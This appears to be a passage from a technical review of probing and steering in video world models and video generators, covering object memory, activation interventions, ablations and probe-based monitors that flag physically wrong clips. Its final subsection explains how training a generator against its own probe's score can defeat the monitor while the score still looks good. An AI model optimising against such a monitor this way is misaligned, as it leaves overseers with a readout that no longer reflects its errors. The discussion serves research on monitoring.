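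FloWM's memory is the nearest thing to a positive control because its designers built in the ability to track hidden objects, so the model should pass a test for them. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) probed this memory. FloWM received 70 frames and then predicted 70 more steps from the agent's actions alone, and the probes were scored on whether they identified the exact cell of each block. A linear probe that read one cell at a time located 66 per cent of the blocks that would have been out of view, while a convolutional probe that read the whole map located 89 per cent. For blocks in view, the linear probe located 96 per cent and the convolutional probe 97 per cent.

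The larger probe has about 7 million weights for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM, so it may compute some positions that the memory doesn't store in the right place. If so, 66 per cent is the safer figure for what the memory keeps in an easily readable form, though the two probes differ in both size and reach. That is still far above chance (below 0.1 per cent), and it shows that probes can find hidden objects in a video model with a memory that can store them.

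The memory works only for the kinds of motion its designers anticipated. The convolutional probe found about 4 per cent of blocks that moved diagonally or two cells at a time, and retraining raised this to at most 13 per cent. McMillen and Yilmaz also tested a conventional tracker that stores a position and velocity for each block. It found 91 per cent of out-of-view blocks in the standard rooms, but the simulator gave it each visible block's position, so the comparison doesn't show that it would do as well from pixels.

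The main gap is that nobody seems to have run a test like Xie and Alanwar's on a large video diffusion model. The test clip would have to end while the ball is still hidden, because Wan and CogVideoX receive all frames of a clip at once, each with some noise, and a probe on the tokens of a closed box could otherwise detect the ball from later frames in which it has come out. The test would also need a matching clip in which the ball leaves the frame, because an increased tendency to predict a ball somewhere in the scene was enough to make Cosmos look as if it remembered the moving box.

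## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

The third dispute is over whether a video model uses the quantities that probes recover from it. A ball's speed may be in the activations even though no later block uses it. Researchers who think that models hold more than their frames show expect such quantities to shape the video. Methodological sceptics want this demonstrated, which a higher probe score can't do. The usual test is to intervene on the activations.

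### What an intervention adds to decoding

Changing an activation can show whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes from it. Suppose two entries of an activation vector are both +1 when a ball rolls right and −1 when it rolls left, but the later blocks depend only on the second entry. A probe on either entry predicts the direction perfectly. In a clip where the ball would have rolled left, setting the first entry to +1 leaves the video unchanged, while setting the second to +1 makes the ball roll right.

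The example also shows why a failed intervention proves little. A researcher who had found only the first entry would see no effect from changing it and might wrongly conclude that the network ignores direction.

Successful interventions can mislead too. During training, each block receives only the activations that earlier blocks normally produce. A strong push gives it unfamiliar activations, and the video may smear or collapse, which shows little more than that the network is fragile. A push can also change more than its target. If a push towards "right" makes the whole picture slide to the right, a tracker will record a ball moving right even though the camera moved, not the ball. Researchers therefore need controls, such as the same push reversed or a random push of equal size.

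Measuring the finished video with an independent tool is a much better way to test a push than rereading the probe that supplied it at the same block. A linear probe returns w·h + b for an activation vector h, so adding a step of length α along the probe's own direction, w/‖w‖, raises the readout by α‖w‖ for any h. With w = (3, 4), which has length 5, a step of 2 adds (1.2, 1.6) to h and raises the readout by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. The probe would show this increase even if the push had no effect on the video.

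### Edits that show in the picture

The early case comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion, where Chen and colleagues had used linear probes to find a layout of the scene. To test whether the network uses this layout, they tried to move the main object while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. For each of 371 test images, all 512 pixels wide, they made five new outlines by shifting the object 90 to 120 pixels sideways and 90 to 120 pixels up or down. They then adjusted the activations of attention layers in the later half of the network until the frozen probe predicted the new outline. They made these adjustments only in the first five of 15 denoising steps, then let the network finish the image.

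A separate model, TRACER, then outlined the object in the finished images. Its outlines matched the requested ones with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, against 0.46 for the null baseline. The baseline is well above zero probably because a large object still covers much of its old place after such a shift. A similar edit of the depth map gave a median error of 0.63 between the requested and resulting depth, against 1.02 for the baseline. This is good evidence that the network uses the layout, because TRACER used only the finished images and random damage would be unlikely to put an object where the researchers had chosen. Edits in later steps did not effectively move the object, as one would expect if the network settles the layout early.

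Kneifl and colleagues ran the closest equivalent in video diffusion transformers, with the direction in which a ball rolls. They fitted a probe to the activations of all tokens without averaging them, so the probe's weights form a separate vector d for each token position. At one block, and only in the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, they rotated each token's activation h part of the way towards its vector:

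h ← [sin((1 − α)θ) · h + sin(αθ) · d] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between h and d, and α is the strength, which was 0.275 for Wan 2.1 and 0.25 for the other two models. If h = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), the angle is 90 degrees, and a strength of 0.25 turns h by 22.5 degrees to about (0.92, 0.38). The length of h stays 1, whereas adding part of d would increase it. Rotation therefore reduces the risk of producing activations that the later blocks can't handle.

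Without intervention, the ball rolls left in the models' videos for every seed in the test. The researchers tracked the ball in the finished frames with Mask R-CNN and classified each clip as left, right or unclear. The table gives the percentage of clips in each class.

| Intervention and result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "right", ball rolls right | 45 | 35 | 31 |
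| Prompt asks for "right", ball rolls right | 30 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Push towards "left", ball rolls right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push towards "left", ball still rolls left | 77 | 50 | 33 |

The push turned the ball around in all three models and the reversed push never did, so the probe's direction influences the motion. The probe was trained on simulator clips with added noise, but pushing along its direction still turned the ball around while the models were generating their own clips. This partly answers the objection that such probes measure only how a network processes finished footage.

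The last row of the table is less encouraging. The ball in these clips was already rolling left, so a push towards "left" should not have changed them. Instead, 23 per cent of the clips from Wan, half of those from CogVideoX and two thirds of those from Open-Sora became unclear, meaning that the ball's path was vertical or ambiguous, the picture degraded or extra objects appeared. The push evidently disturbs much besides the direction. Kneifl and colleagues don't say how many of the clips that the rightward push failed to flip were also unclear.

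The comparison with the prompt is convincing for CogVideoX and Open-Sora but weaker for Wan. With 50 to 60 clips in each group, Wan's gap between 45 and 30 per cent is only about 1.7 standard errors, treating the groups as independent. The number of clips is uncertain because Kneifl and colleagues report 52 seeds for every model, but no whole number out of 52 gives 45, 30 or 1.7 per cent, while 27, 18 and 1 out of 60 do. The steered block and the strength also differ between models, which suggests the team searched for settings that worked. If they searched on the same seeds they used for the final test, the rates for the push are somewhat too high.

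It is also unclear what the push changes. A probe with a separate vector for each token can tell a rightward roll from a leftward one by where the ball is late in the clip. Its weights may then mark the right side of the later frames as containing a ball. Pushing along those weights would move the ball to the right even if the network does not represent direction of motion separately. The result still shows that these activations affect where the ball goes. To test whether the network represents direction itself, researchers could apply the same vectors to a scene where the ball starts elsewhere or the camera views it from another side.

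### One quantity spread over many numbers

The other quantities that Kneifl and colleagues could decode, including speed and gravity, have not passed this test. Their accurate probes for these quantities use activations averaged over tokens into one vector per clip. Probes without averaging have a huge number of weights and fail when trained on only a few hundred clips. Pushing every token along the averaged vector didn't work either, even for left and right. Weak pushes flipped no more clips than chance, and stronger ones made the video smear, pan or collapse before the ball reversed direction.

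Averaging the vector over all tokens weakens the push. Suppose a clip has 100 tokens and the vector that turns the ball has length 1 on the three tokens that cover it and is zero elsewhere. The average has length 0.03. Applied to all 100 tokens, its total squared length is 100 × 0.0009 = 0.09, compared with 3 for the original, so 3 per cent is left. Kneifl and colleagues measured a loss of about this size for one direction they tested. Increasing the strength mostly adds a uniform change to the background. They suggest pushing only the tokens on the object, but during generation nobody knows in advance where the object will be. For gravity, the evidence from these models is still only that a probe can read it.

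In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found another kind of spreading, across the features within a layer. They studied three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2, which are encoders that don't generate video. In V-JEPA 2, a linear probe's accuracy at telling possible from impossible IntPhys clips rises sharply roughly a third of the way through the network, from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent. It peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the output. The large VideoMAE-v2 shows a similar rise, but its smaller versions don't show it reliably.

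To see which quantities appear at that depth, Joseph and colleagues rendered short clips of a rolling ball with known motion. A probe could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. They conclude that the network gets acceleration without first computing velocity, but their clips can't show this. The ball always starts from rest in the acceleration set, so a probe can get the acceleration right by reading the speed. For example, half a second in, a ball that accelerates at 4 metres per second squared moves at 2 metres per second, and one that accelerates at 8 moves at 4.

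The finding on direction is more solid. In the layers where direction becomes readable, the activation y of many units follows a smooth curve in the ball's direction θ:

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

Each unit is therefore most active at a preferred direction, and the preferred directions across the layer cover the whole circle. If four units prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, their activations for a ball moving at 90 degrees are 0, 1, 0 and −1 (leaving out β₀), and only the pattern over all four gives the angle. Neuroscientists have described a similar code in the parts of the primate brain that process motion.

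The network also holds many copies of this pattern. To count them, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the activations that the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. They had to remove about 40 to 50 independent features where direction first becomes readable and up to 80 near the output. For plausibility, they had to remove about 20.

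This redundancy makes steering difficult. If ten copies of the direction contribute equally to a readout and a researcher changes one, the readout moves by only a tenth. Joseph and colleagues tested this in V-JEPA 2's smallest version, on clips of a ball moving in one of eight directions. They edited the activations at layer 8 to make every clip appear to show a ball moving at 90 degrees. Without the edit, the readout was 82.9 degrees away from the target on average. Editing along 1 to 5 probes left it more than 50 degrees away, while editing along 20 brought it to within 11.9 degrees.

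The per-token pushes in diffusion transformers also change many numbers at once, so both studies suggest that a single vector is usually not enough to control motion. A failed push along one probe direction is therefore especially weak evidence that a network doesn't use the quantity the probe reads.

### Pushes that cannot fail

For the 11.9-degree result, Joseph and colleagues scored the edit with a separate probe, trained on clips they had not used to find the steering directions. This is much better than reusing the steering probes, because it shows that the edit changed the direction code in general. But the separate probe still read activations at the edited layer. The experiment shows how the network stores direction but leaves open whether later layers use it. A fuller test would pass the edited activations to V-JEPA 2's predictor and check whether it now predicts the ball further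 along the new path.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) makes a stronger claim but supports it with a weaker test. Alam trains a linear probe at each layer of VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer encoder, to tell possible from impossible IntPhys clips. The best layer, layer 5, reaches 70.1 per cent. Alam then adds a multiple of that probe's weight vector to every token. At a strength of +5, the probe's average probability that a clip is impossible rises from 0.595 to 1.0, and at −5 it drops to about 0. Because the probe had already labelled about three quarters of the 72 test clips impossible, the positive push changes its label on 25 per cent of them and the negative push on 75 per cent.

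These verdicts come from the probe at layer 5, so the numbers follow from the arithmetic of adding a probe's own direction to its input. They would be much the same if no later layer used the direction. Alam also reports that the push works when added at any of layers 0 to 5 and does nothing at layers 6 to 11, and takes this as evidence that physics is represented in the earlier layers. But a change at layer 8 can't affect layer 5, which the network has already computed, so the same cut-off would appear after whichever layer the researcher chose for the readout.

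The probe is also doubtful. Layer 0 scores 69.8 per cent, almost the same as layer 5, so plausibility does not become readable at any particular depth in this network. Alam notes that a probe trained on 216 clips with 768 features sometimes learns the direction the wrong way round, and so reverses any probe that scores below 50 per cent and reports the corrected accuracy. This raises the scores of probes that are only guessing. The reversal may come from the way IntPhys pairs its clips. If the possible version of a scene is in the training set and its nearly identical impossible twin is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the scene will give the twin the wrong label. The test that matters, which Alam lists as future work, is whether running the pushed activations through VideoMAE's decoder changes the reconstructed pixels.

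Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, measured the model's own predictions instead. The study covers IRIS and DIAMOND, two small world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, in which reinforcement-learning agents can practise. IRIS turns each frame into a four-by-four grid of discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a 10-layer transformer. DIAMOND is a diffusion model built on a U-Net. Zhang took the true positions and scores from the game's memory and trained linear probes to predict them, using 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the best R² for Breakout.

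| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paddle and game score results are not evidence about the models, because the same probe reads both from the raw picture. The apparent success with the ball depends on a suspect baseline. A weighted sum of pixels should give the position of a small ball against a plain background fairly well, so the pixel probe's score of −1.31 suggests that it overfitted the thousands of pixel values. Probes on shuffled labels also did badly, scoring about −0.5 where a well-regularised probe would score near 0. In IRIS, a probe on the stage that turns frames into tokens already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, so the transformer adds only 0.02.

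Zhang intervened only on IRIS, pushing the activations at layer 5 along each probe's direction and measuring how much the predicted probabilities for the next token changed. Zhang measured this change with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The size of the push correlated with the size of the change at 0.96 or more for every property. Zhang concludes from this that the network uses the representations.

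A correlation like that is close to unavoidable because, for small pushes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the push in any direction that has an effect. Evenly spaced numbers from 0 upwards have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares, so a random direction would probably give the same figure. A control with random pushes of equal length would show whether the probe's directions differ in effect from random ones.

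The absolute sizes are more informative. At the strongest push, the divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. If these are in natural-log units, the first is like changing a coin's chance of heads from 50 to 53 per cent and the second like changing it to 63 per cent. Zhang infers that the model relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's. That may be right, but the divergence reflects any change in the prediction. To show that the model uses the ball's position, Zhang would need a predicted frame in which the ball had moved as the push specified.

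### Damage to parts of the network

Researchers can also remove or corrupt a component and see what the network can no longer do. This doesn't require a direction from a probe, but it is harder to tell whether the damage affects one ability or all of them.

Joseph and colleagues handled this problem well. They found that attention heads focused on nearby patches and moments appear in V-JEPA 2 at about the depth where direction becomes readable. In those layers, they blocked attention to tokens within a certain distance, then measured two abilities that depend on motion and one that doesn't, naming the object in a still ImageNet picture. Distances in space are in patches on a 14 by 14 grid, and distances in time are in steps of two frames.

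| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | IntPhys (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Up to 3 steps away | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Up to 3 patches, and up to 1 step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

ImageNet accuracy hardly changes in these rows, so the damage is fairly specific to motion, though much wider blocking lowers ImageNet accuracy to as little as 11.2 per cent. The two motion abilities also don't always fail together. Blocking attention in time reduces IntPhys accuracy to chance while direction remains readable, and the combined block makes direction nearly unreadable while IntPhys accuracy stays at 61.7 per cent.

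This fits another of their results, that the features probes use for direction overlap with those for plausibility no more than two random sets of the same size would. Joseph and colleagues take this to mean that the network, unlike a physics engine, has no general store of physical variables that it reuses for different tasks. The evidence for separate features is strong, but IntPhys is a poor test of reuse. An object that vanishes behind a screen is physically implausible whether it was moving left or right, so plausibility would be unrelated to direction even in a physics engine.

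Esmati and colleagues ran the block-corruption test from the first section on video generators. They used 180 physically possible scenes and damaged one block at a time with noise of half the spread of each token's own values. They measured "probe surprise", which is the plausibility probe's score for "implausible" minus its score for "plausible". For example, if those scores are 0.4 and 1.4 for the undamaged video and 0.9 and 1.1 for the damaged one, surprise rises from −1.0 to −0.2, and the block gets a shift of 0.8.

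In the smallest model, WAN-1.3B, the shift was largest for blocks 0 to 8, peaking at blocks 3 to 5, although probes read plausibility best from block 22. In CogVideoX-2B the first few blocks mattered most, and in LTX-2B both the early and the late ones did. So the blocks that most affect the result are not the ones where probes read plausibility best. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the network establishes physical structure early, but that a linear probe can easily read it only later. This has some support from steering, since Kneifl and colleagues turned the ball around in a later version of CogVideoX by intervening at block 3 of 42.

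A simpler explanation for the early blocks, however, is that an error in block 3 passes through 26 further blocks at every denoising step, and each can make it worse, whether or not the error involves physics. To show that these blocks matter for physics in particular, Esmati and colleagues would need a comparison like the ImageNet column, such as how much the same damage reduces picture quality.

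Using their probes to judge the damaged videos is also a problem, because the probes were trained on clean benchmark clips and the damaged videos may look quite different. An unfamiliar look can shift a probe's readout by a constant, as in the transfer tests by Kneifl and colleagues. In a plausibility probe, such a shift would count as surprise even if no object had vanished or passed through a wall. Human raters, or a tracker that checks whether objects persist, could score the videos instead.

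Zhang replaced individual tokens in IRIS instead of corrupting blocks. Each of the 16 tokens covers one part of the game screen, and Zhang replaced them one at a time with zeros, an average token or a random token. The three methods ranked the tokens' importance almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. In Breakout, the most important token by far was the one in the top corner, which covers part of the score and the bricks. Replacing it changed about half of the model's next-token predictions, with a KL divergence above 1.0, hundreds of times the effect of the strongest push along the ball's direction.

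Zhang concludes that tokens containing game objects matter disproportionately. If anything, the results for the ball suggest the opposite. The effect of removing a token correlated with its distance from the ball at about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong, so tokens further from the ball tended to matter more. The corner token is also the first of each frame's 16, and transformers often give the first token in a sequence a special role regardless of its content. Retraining the model with its tokens in a shuffled order would separate the effect of the corner token's place in the sequence from the effect of what it shows.

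## Whether a readout can show that the frames are wrong

The last dispute is whether a readout can help developers who generate training footage for robots find the clips that break the rules of the scene. A person watching the clips will miss some. If models hold more than their frames show, a readout could serve as a second signal, but if they keep no lasting state, it will fail wherever the frames do. Methodological sceptics add that the signal is useful only if it catches mistakes that a good reader of the frames would miss.

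### From supplied clips to the model's own

Most of the probe scores so far come from videos that researchers fed into a network, and much changes when the model generates the clip itself.

A rollout has no label, so a readout of 10 centimetres a second can be wrong only if something outside the clip determines the correct speed, such as an opening scene with only one possible continuation.

Mistakes in generated video also arise differently from those in benchmark clips. In a benchmark clip, a designer has deleted the ball, so the network receives frames that conflict with earlier ones, and a probe can succeed by detecting the conflict. When a model loses track of a ball and generates an empty table, the probe reads the activations that produced the empty table, and these may contain no conflict.

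The activations follow another path as well. Generators normally use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference:

v̂ = v(Z, ∅) + g · [v(Z, c) − v(Z, ∅)]

Here c is the prompt, ∅ means no prompt, and g is the guidance strength. If the model predicts 0.1 for one entry of the latent without the prompt and 0.2 with it, a strength of 6 gives 0.7, far above both. Over many steps, guidance can move the latent away from the blends of clip and noise on which researchers train most probes. Inversion does not solve this unless it includes the same guidance, because otherwise it recovers an unguided path.

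*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) inserted errors into reasoning texts and trained probes to detect them from a language model's activations. The probes detected the errors with an AUC above 0.98, but were at or near chance (0.49 for Llama-3.2-3B) at predicting which errors would make the model's own final answer wrong. A video probe could likewise recognise planted violations but miss the generator's own.

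### Dropping weak clips before they finish

Tang and colleagues tested a probe on a generator's own clips and used it while the generator was running. They started with 3,563 clips from seven other generators. Human annotators had rated each clip for physical common sense. Tang and colleagues added noise to each clip at one of three levels, ran CogVideoX-2B on it once, and averaged the tokens of each latent frame into one vector. A logistic regression then predicted the human label from the clip's 13 vectors.

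Of the five blocks tested, block 10 of 30 was usually the best. A probe on that block had an AUC of 0.606 at the lowest noise level and 0.638 at the highest, compared with about 0.54 for the same probe on the noisy latent. The signal is real but weak, since the probe ranks a random plausible clip above a random implausible one only about 61% to 64% of the time.

Two of Tang and colleagues' controls check whether what the probe detects concerns physics. The first accounts for which generator made the clip. The activations cluster strongly by generator, so a probe could do well by recognising a generator whose clips are usually bad. They therefore trained and tested a separate probe on each generator's clips. The AUC ranged from 0.534 for Pika to 0.712 for LaVie, with a mean of 0.611. When they trained a probe on one generator's clips and tested it on another's, the mean dropped to 0.538, so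 what the probe detects is mostly specific to one generator.

The second control is for visual quality. VQAScore predicted the physics label with an AUC of only 0.555, and removing the part of the activations that correlates with it left the probe's AUC nearly unchanged. This control is weaker than it seems, because VQAScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt. A clip can match its prompt and still flicker or smear, and annotators may also give such clips lower physics ratings.

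Because probes transfer poorly between generators, Tang and colleagues trained a separate small network, called a verifier, for each generator they wanted to improve. It has one attention layer, in which each latent frame attends only to itself and earlier frames. On held-out clips, the verifiers had an AUC of 0.684 for CogVideoX-2B, 0.660 for CogVideoX-5B and 0.657 for the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1. The denoising loss, which *LikePhys* uses as its measure, had AUCs of 0.554, 0.488 and 0.627 on the same clips.

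These scores are probably a little high, because Tang and colleagues also used the held-out clips to choose the block and to decide when to stop training. CogVideoX-2B had only 343 labelled clips, of which about 51 were held out, so the standard error of its AUC is about 0.08.

The verifier then selects among partly denoised clips. The generator starts four clips from different noise and runs 20 of its 50 denoising steps on each. The verifier scores the activations and drops the two weakest clips. After 10 more steps it drops one of the remaining two, and the last clip runs to the end. This takes 4 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 120 clip-steps, compared with 200 for finishing all four. Scoring adds about 5 per cent. On CogVideoX-2B, the total time fell by 37 per cent, from 778 to 490 seconds, but generating one clip without selection takes 204 seconds.

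The table gives the finished clips' scores on PhyGenBench, a benchmark of 160 prompts that cover 27 physical laws. Automatic judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, score the clips, and higher scores are better.

| Method | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | Wan 2.1 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip | 0.370 | 0.363 | 0.569 |
| Four clips, random choice | 0.490 | – | – |
| Four finished clips, verifier's choice | 0.515 | – | – |
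| Four clips, verifier drops the weak ones early | 0.515 | 0.365 | 0.612 |
| The same, with steering by the verifier | – | 0.496 | 0.606 |

Early selection did no worse than finishing all four clips first. But the gain from 0.370 to 0.515 overstates the verifier's effect. Choosing one of four clips at random is, on average, the same as generating one clip. Tang and colleagues credit the rise from 0.370 to 0.490 under random choice to using several clips, but a likelier cause is that they took the 0.370 from the benchmark's own paper, which may have used other settings. The fair comparison is 0.515 against 0.490, a gain of 0.025. On the two larger models, where they ran the single-clip baseline themselves, the gains were 0.002 and 0.043.

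Steering had a larger effect on CogVideoX-5B. Between the two selection points, Tang and colleagues used the verifier's gradient to nudge the latent towards a higher score, which raised the benchmark result from 0.365 to 0.496. Steering did not help on Wan, where the judge rated 157 of 160 comparisons with the original model as ties.

The labels come from people who watched finished clips, so the verifier predicts what a viewer would say, and none of this involves facts that can't be seen in the frames. The verifier makes its prediction after 20 of the 50 steps, which saves computing. An untried alternative is a judge that evaluates the model's own estimate of the finished clip at that step.

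### Scores from the generator's own error

A generator can also rate its clips without a probe or labels. *Proprio* (Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues, 2026) does this with nearly the same denoising loss that *LikePhys* applied, mostly with poor results, to simulated pairs. It computes this loss, called the residual, at middle noise levels, gives more weight to regions that move, and weights each noise level by the inverse of the residual's variance over repeated draws. If two levels have residuals of 0.30 and 0.50 and variances of 0.01 and 0.04, their weights are 100 and 25, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34.

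They generated 16 clips per scene and kept the one with the lowest score. A competing method, from *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), uses only the finished frames and measures V-JEPA 2's surprise in short windows along the clip. The table gives results on Physics-IQ, which compares a generated continuation with what happened in a real filmed scene.

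| How the clip was chosen | Wan 2.2 (5B) | TurboDiffusion Wan 2.2 (14B) | HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.45 | 31.25 | 31.63 |
| By a vision-language model | 28.51 | 31.32 | 32.23 |
| By V-JEPA 2's prediction error | 32.40 | 34.67 | 34.75 |
| By the generator's own residual | 32.46 | 35.13 | 35.13 |

Choosing clips by either score beats choosing at random, but the generator's residual beats V-JEPA 2 by less than half a point. On clips from text prompts, the share of Wan 2.2 clips that passed for physical common sense was 69.8 per cent with the residual and 66.1 per cent with V-JEPA 2, while for HunyuanVideo both gave 78.3 per cent. So far, access to the generator's internals has added little to what V-JEPA 2 can get from the frames.

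Human judgements agreed moderately well with the residual. Hassan and colleagues showed raters a low-scoring and a high-scoring clip of the same scene, and the raters found the low-scoring one more physically plausible in 67.3 per cent of comparisons. In a separate check, the residual was lower for a real video than for the model's own faulty version in 82.2 per cent of pairs, but real and generated videos differ in more than physics.

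The residual can miss errors in unseen state because it is low when a clip is typical of what the generator produces. If a generator usually leaves a match unburned behind a sheet of cardboard, the residual for a clip with that error will probably be low. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover dynamics that the model never learned.

### Errors measured against a simulator

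Human ratings can't show whether a generated future was the right one. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, could check this because they trained a world model of 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and compared its rollouts with what happened in the simulator. They tested three internal signals, none of which needs labels:

- The round-trip residual decodes the predicted latent into a frame, encodes the frame again, and measures how far the result is from the original latent.
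- Flow instability measures how much the model's estimate of the next latent changes during the later denoising steps.
- Seed variance measures how much the prediction changes when the model starts from different noise.

All three signals grow when more is moving in the scene, whether or not the model is wrong, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of change. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each corrected signal had a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the rollout's error. This is the best evidence that signals from inside a model track mistakes in its own rollouts. But the correlation pools 200 tasks, so part of it may only reflect that some tasks are harder than others. The error is also measured as a difference in pixels, so a small object in the wrong place barely raises it.

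In one example, Hansen and Wang gave the model a maze that was not in its training data, and it drew the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of another maze. A viewer who had never seen the real maze could not tell that the walls were wrong. The round-trip residual is meant to detect this type of error, and it averaged 3.86 on ten unfamiliar tasks. After they retrained the model on 50 human-played episodes per task, the residual fell to 1.00, and the rollouts went from far worse than repeating the last frame to better.

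Such signals measure uncertainty, not error. In the example of the cat that should have jumped onto the bed while the camera was away, the seed variance is high if five runs show the cat on the bed three times and on the floor twice. If all five show it on the floor, the variance is low even though every clip is wrong.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) adds a separate detector to a world model that predicts DINOv2 features of the next frame. The detector is a small network trained only on real transitions. It receives the current state and a noisy version of the true next state, and learns how to move the noisy state back to a valid one. When it receives the world model's prediction instead, the length of the move it suggests measures how wrong the prediction is, and the length at each token shows where the error is. In two simulated navigation tasks, it detected wrong predictions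 with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.69. Half of the test predictions counted as wrong by design.

The detector can't flag a wrong prediction that would have been valid after a different action. If the agent should have turned left and the model shows it turning right, the resulting state is still possible. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to catch such cases with a second network that infers the action from the states before and after it, but it did no better than chance (0.49). The predictions were mostly consistent with the action even when they were wrong. Objects that change out of view are a similar problem, because a state such as a cat on the floor is valid in itself.

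A probe can also give a confidence for each part of the picture. According to Alrasheed and colleagues, *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) does this for generated video with a supervised probe on the generator's internal features. Unlike a single score for the whole clip, these confidences show a viewer which parts to check.

### How many alarms would be false

These studies mainly report AUCs, correlations and preferences, which describe how well a score ranks clips. A person who gets an alarm needs to know how often alarms are right, and that depends on how common errors are.

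As an illustration, take a detector that is right 81 per cent of the time on both correct and wrong clips. The figure is close to the average accuracy that Esmati and colleagues report for WAN, although they did not measure it on the model's own output. Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 generated clips are wrong:

| | Clips | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clips | 500 | 405 |
| Correct clips | 9,500 | 1,805 |
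| Total | 10,000 | 2,210 |

Only 405 of the 2,210 alarms, about 18 per cent, are right. For half of the alarms to be right while the detector still catches 81 per cent of the errors, it could raise a false alarm on only about 4 per cent of correct clips.

Whether 18 per cent precision is good enough depends on the use. A viewer who has to check each alarm will spend most of the effort on false ones and may start to ignore them. A developer with plenty of footage could throw away all 2,210 flagged clips. Of the 7,790 that remain, 95 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5 to 1.2 per cent. Choosing the best of several clips, as Tang and colleagues do, needs no alarm.

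When most clips are wrong, a readout that flags a clip as wrong is nearly always right, but the flag gives the viewer little new information. Annotators judged 63 per cent of the labelled CogVideoX-2B clips implausible, and Veo 3 failed more than 90 per cent of the time when something blocked the view of a process.

A detector's false-alarm rate can be limited in advance. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a detector that predicts when a robot will fail at its task. It sets the alarm threshold from successful runs alone, using a method called split conformal calibration. With 99 successful runs and a target of 5 per cent, the threshold is the fifth-highest score among them. A new successful run then exceeds it at most 5 per cent of the time, if it comes from the same mix of situations as those 99.

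The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. Tang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.684. If the scores of good and bad clips follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 17 per cent of bad clips at that threshold.

### What a working monitor needs

Training a probe requires labels. For plausibility, people can watch clips and rate them, and Tang and colleagues used between 343 and 1,736 rated clips per generator. Nobody can label a hidden ball's position by watching, so those labels have to come from a simulator. A probe trained on simulated footage then has to work on generated footage that looks different.

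Readouts need recalibration for new scenes. Kneifl and colleagues needed ten labelled clips from each new scene to correct theirs. Such labels are easy to get in a simulator but often impossible to get for a clip that a user has generated from a text prompt. A threshold for alarms has the same problem, because its conformal guarantee no longer holds when the new clips differ from the calibration clips.

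The probe also needs the object's position, which Kneifl and colleagues took from the simulator's record. In a generated clip, a tracker can supply the position while the ball is visible. The tracker has nothing to follow once the ball goes behind a box, which is when the readout would be most useful.

The computing resources a probe needs depend on when it runs. During generation, the activations already exist, and the main difficulty is storing them. In the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, one block's output at one denoising step is 32,760 vectors of 5,120 numbers, about 335 megabytes at two bytes per number, so a monitor has to average or discard most of it immediately. If a clip was saved without its activations, a single pass on a noised copy takes little computation, but inversion at the quality Esmati and colleagues recommend takes 100 steps, twice as many as Tang and colleagues use to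 generate a clip.

Finally, the monitor needs access to the network. Users of closed models such as Veo 3 get only the finished video, so either the company runs the probe for them or they need a substitute, such as running an open model on the clip and probing that. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that this works for detecting false statements in text, where one probe on a separate "observer" model reached an average AUC of 0.857 over the output of six language models. The approach looks less promising for video. When Tang and colleagues ran CogVideoX-2B on other generators' clips, a probe trained on one generator's clips hardly worked on another's. An observer also receives only the frames, so it can't recover a state that existed only inside the original generator.

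### Training a generator against its own readout

Training the generator to raise a probe's score could ruin the readout, though developers will be tempted to do it once the score is useful. Suppose a plausibility probe returns the sum of two activation entries, and later blocks depend only on the second. Training can raise the sum through either entry. If it raises only the first, the score improves but the video stays the same.

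Training could also improve the videos while making the probe nearly useless. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 wrong clips and the probe catches 810 of them. Training then fixes 700 of the clips it caught and changes the activations of another 100 so that the probe no longer reacts to them. Of the 300 clips that are still wrong, the probe now catches only 10, or about 3 per cent, so the old figure of 81 per cent would greatly overstate how well it works.

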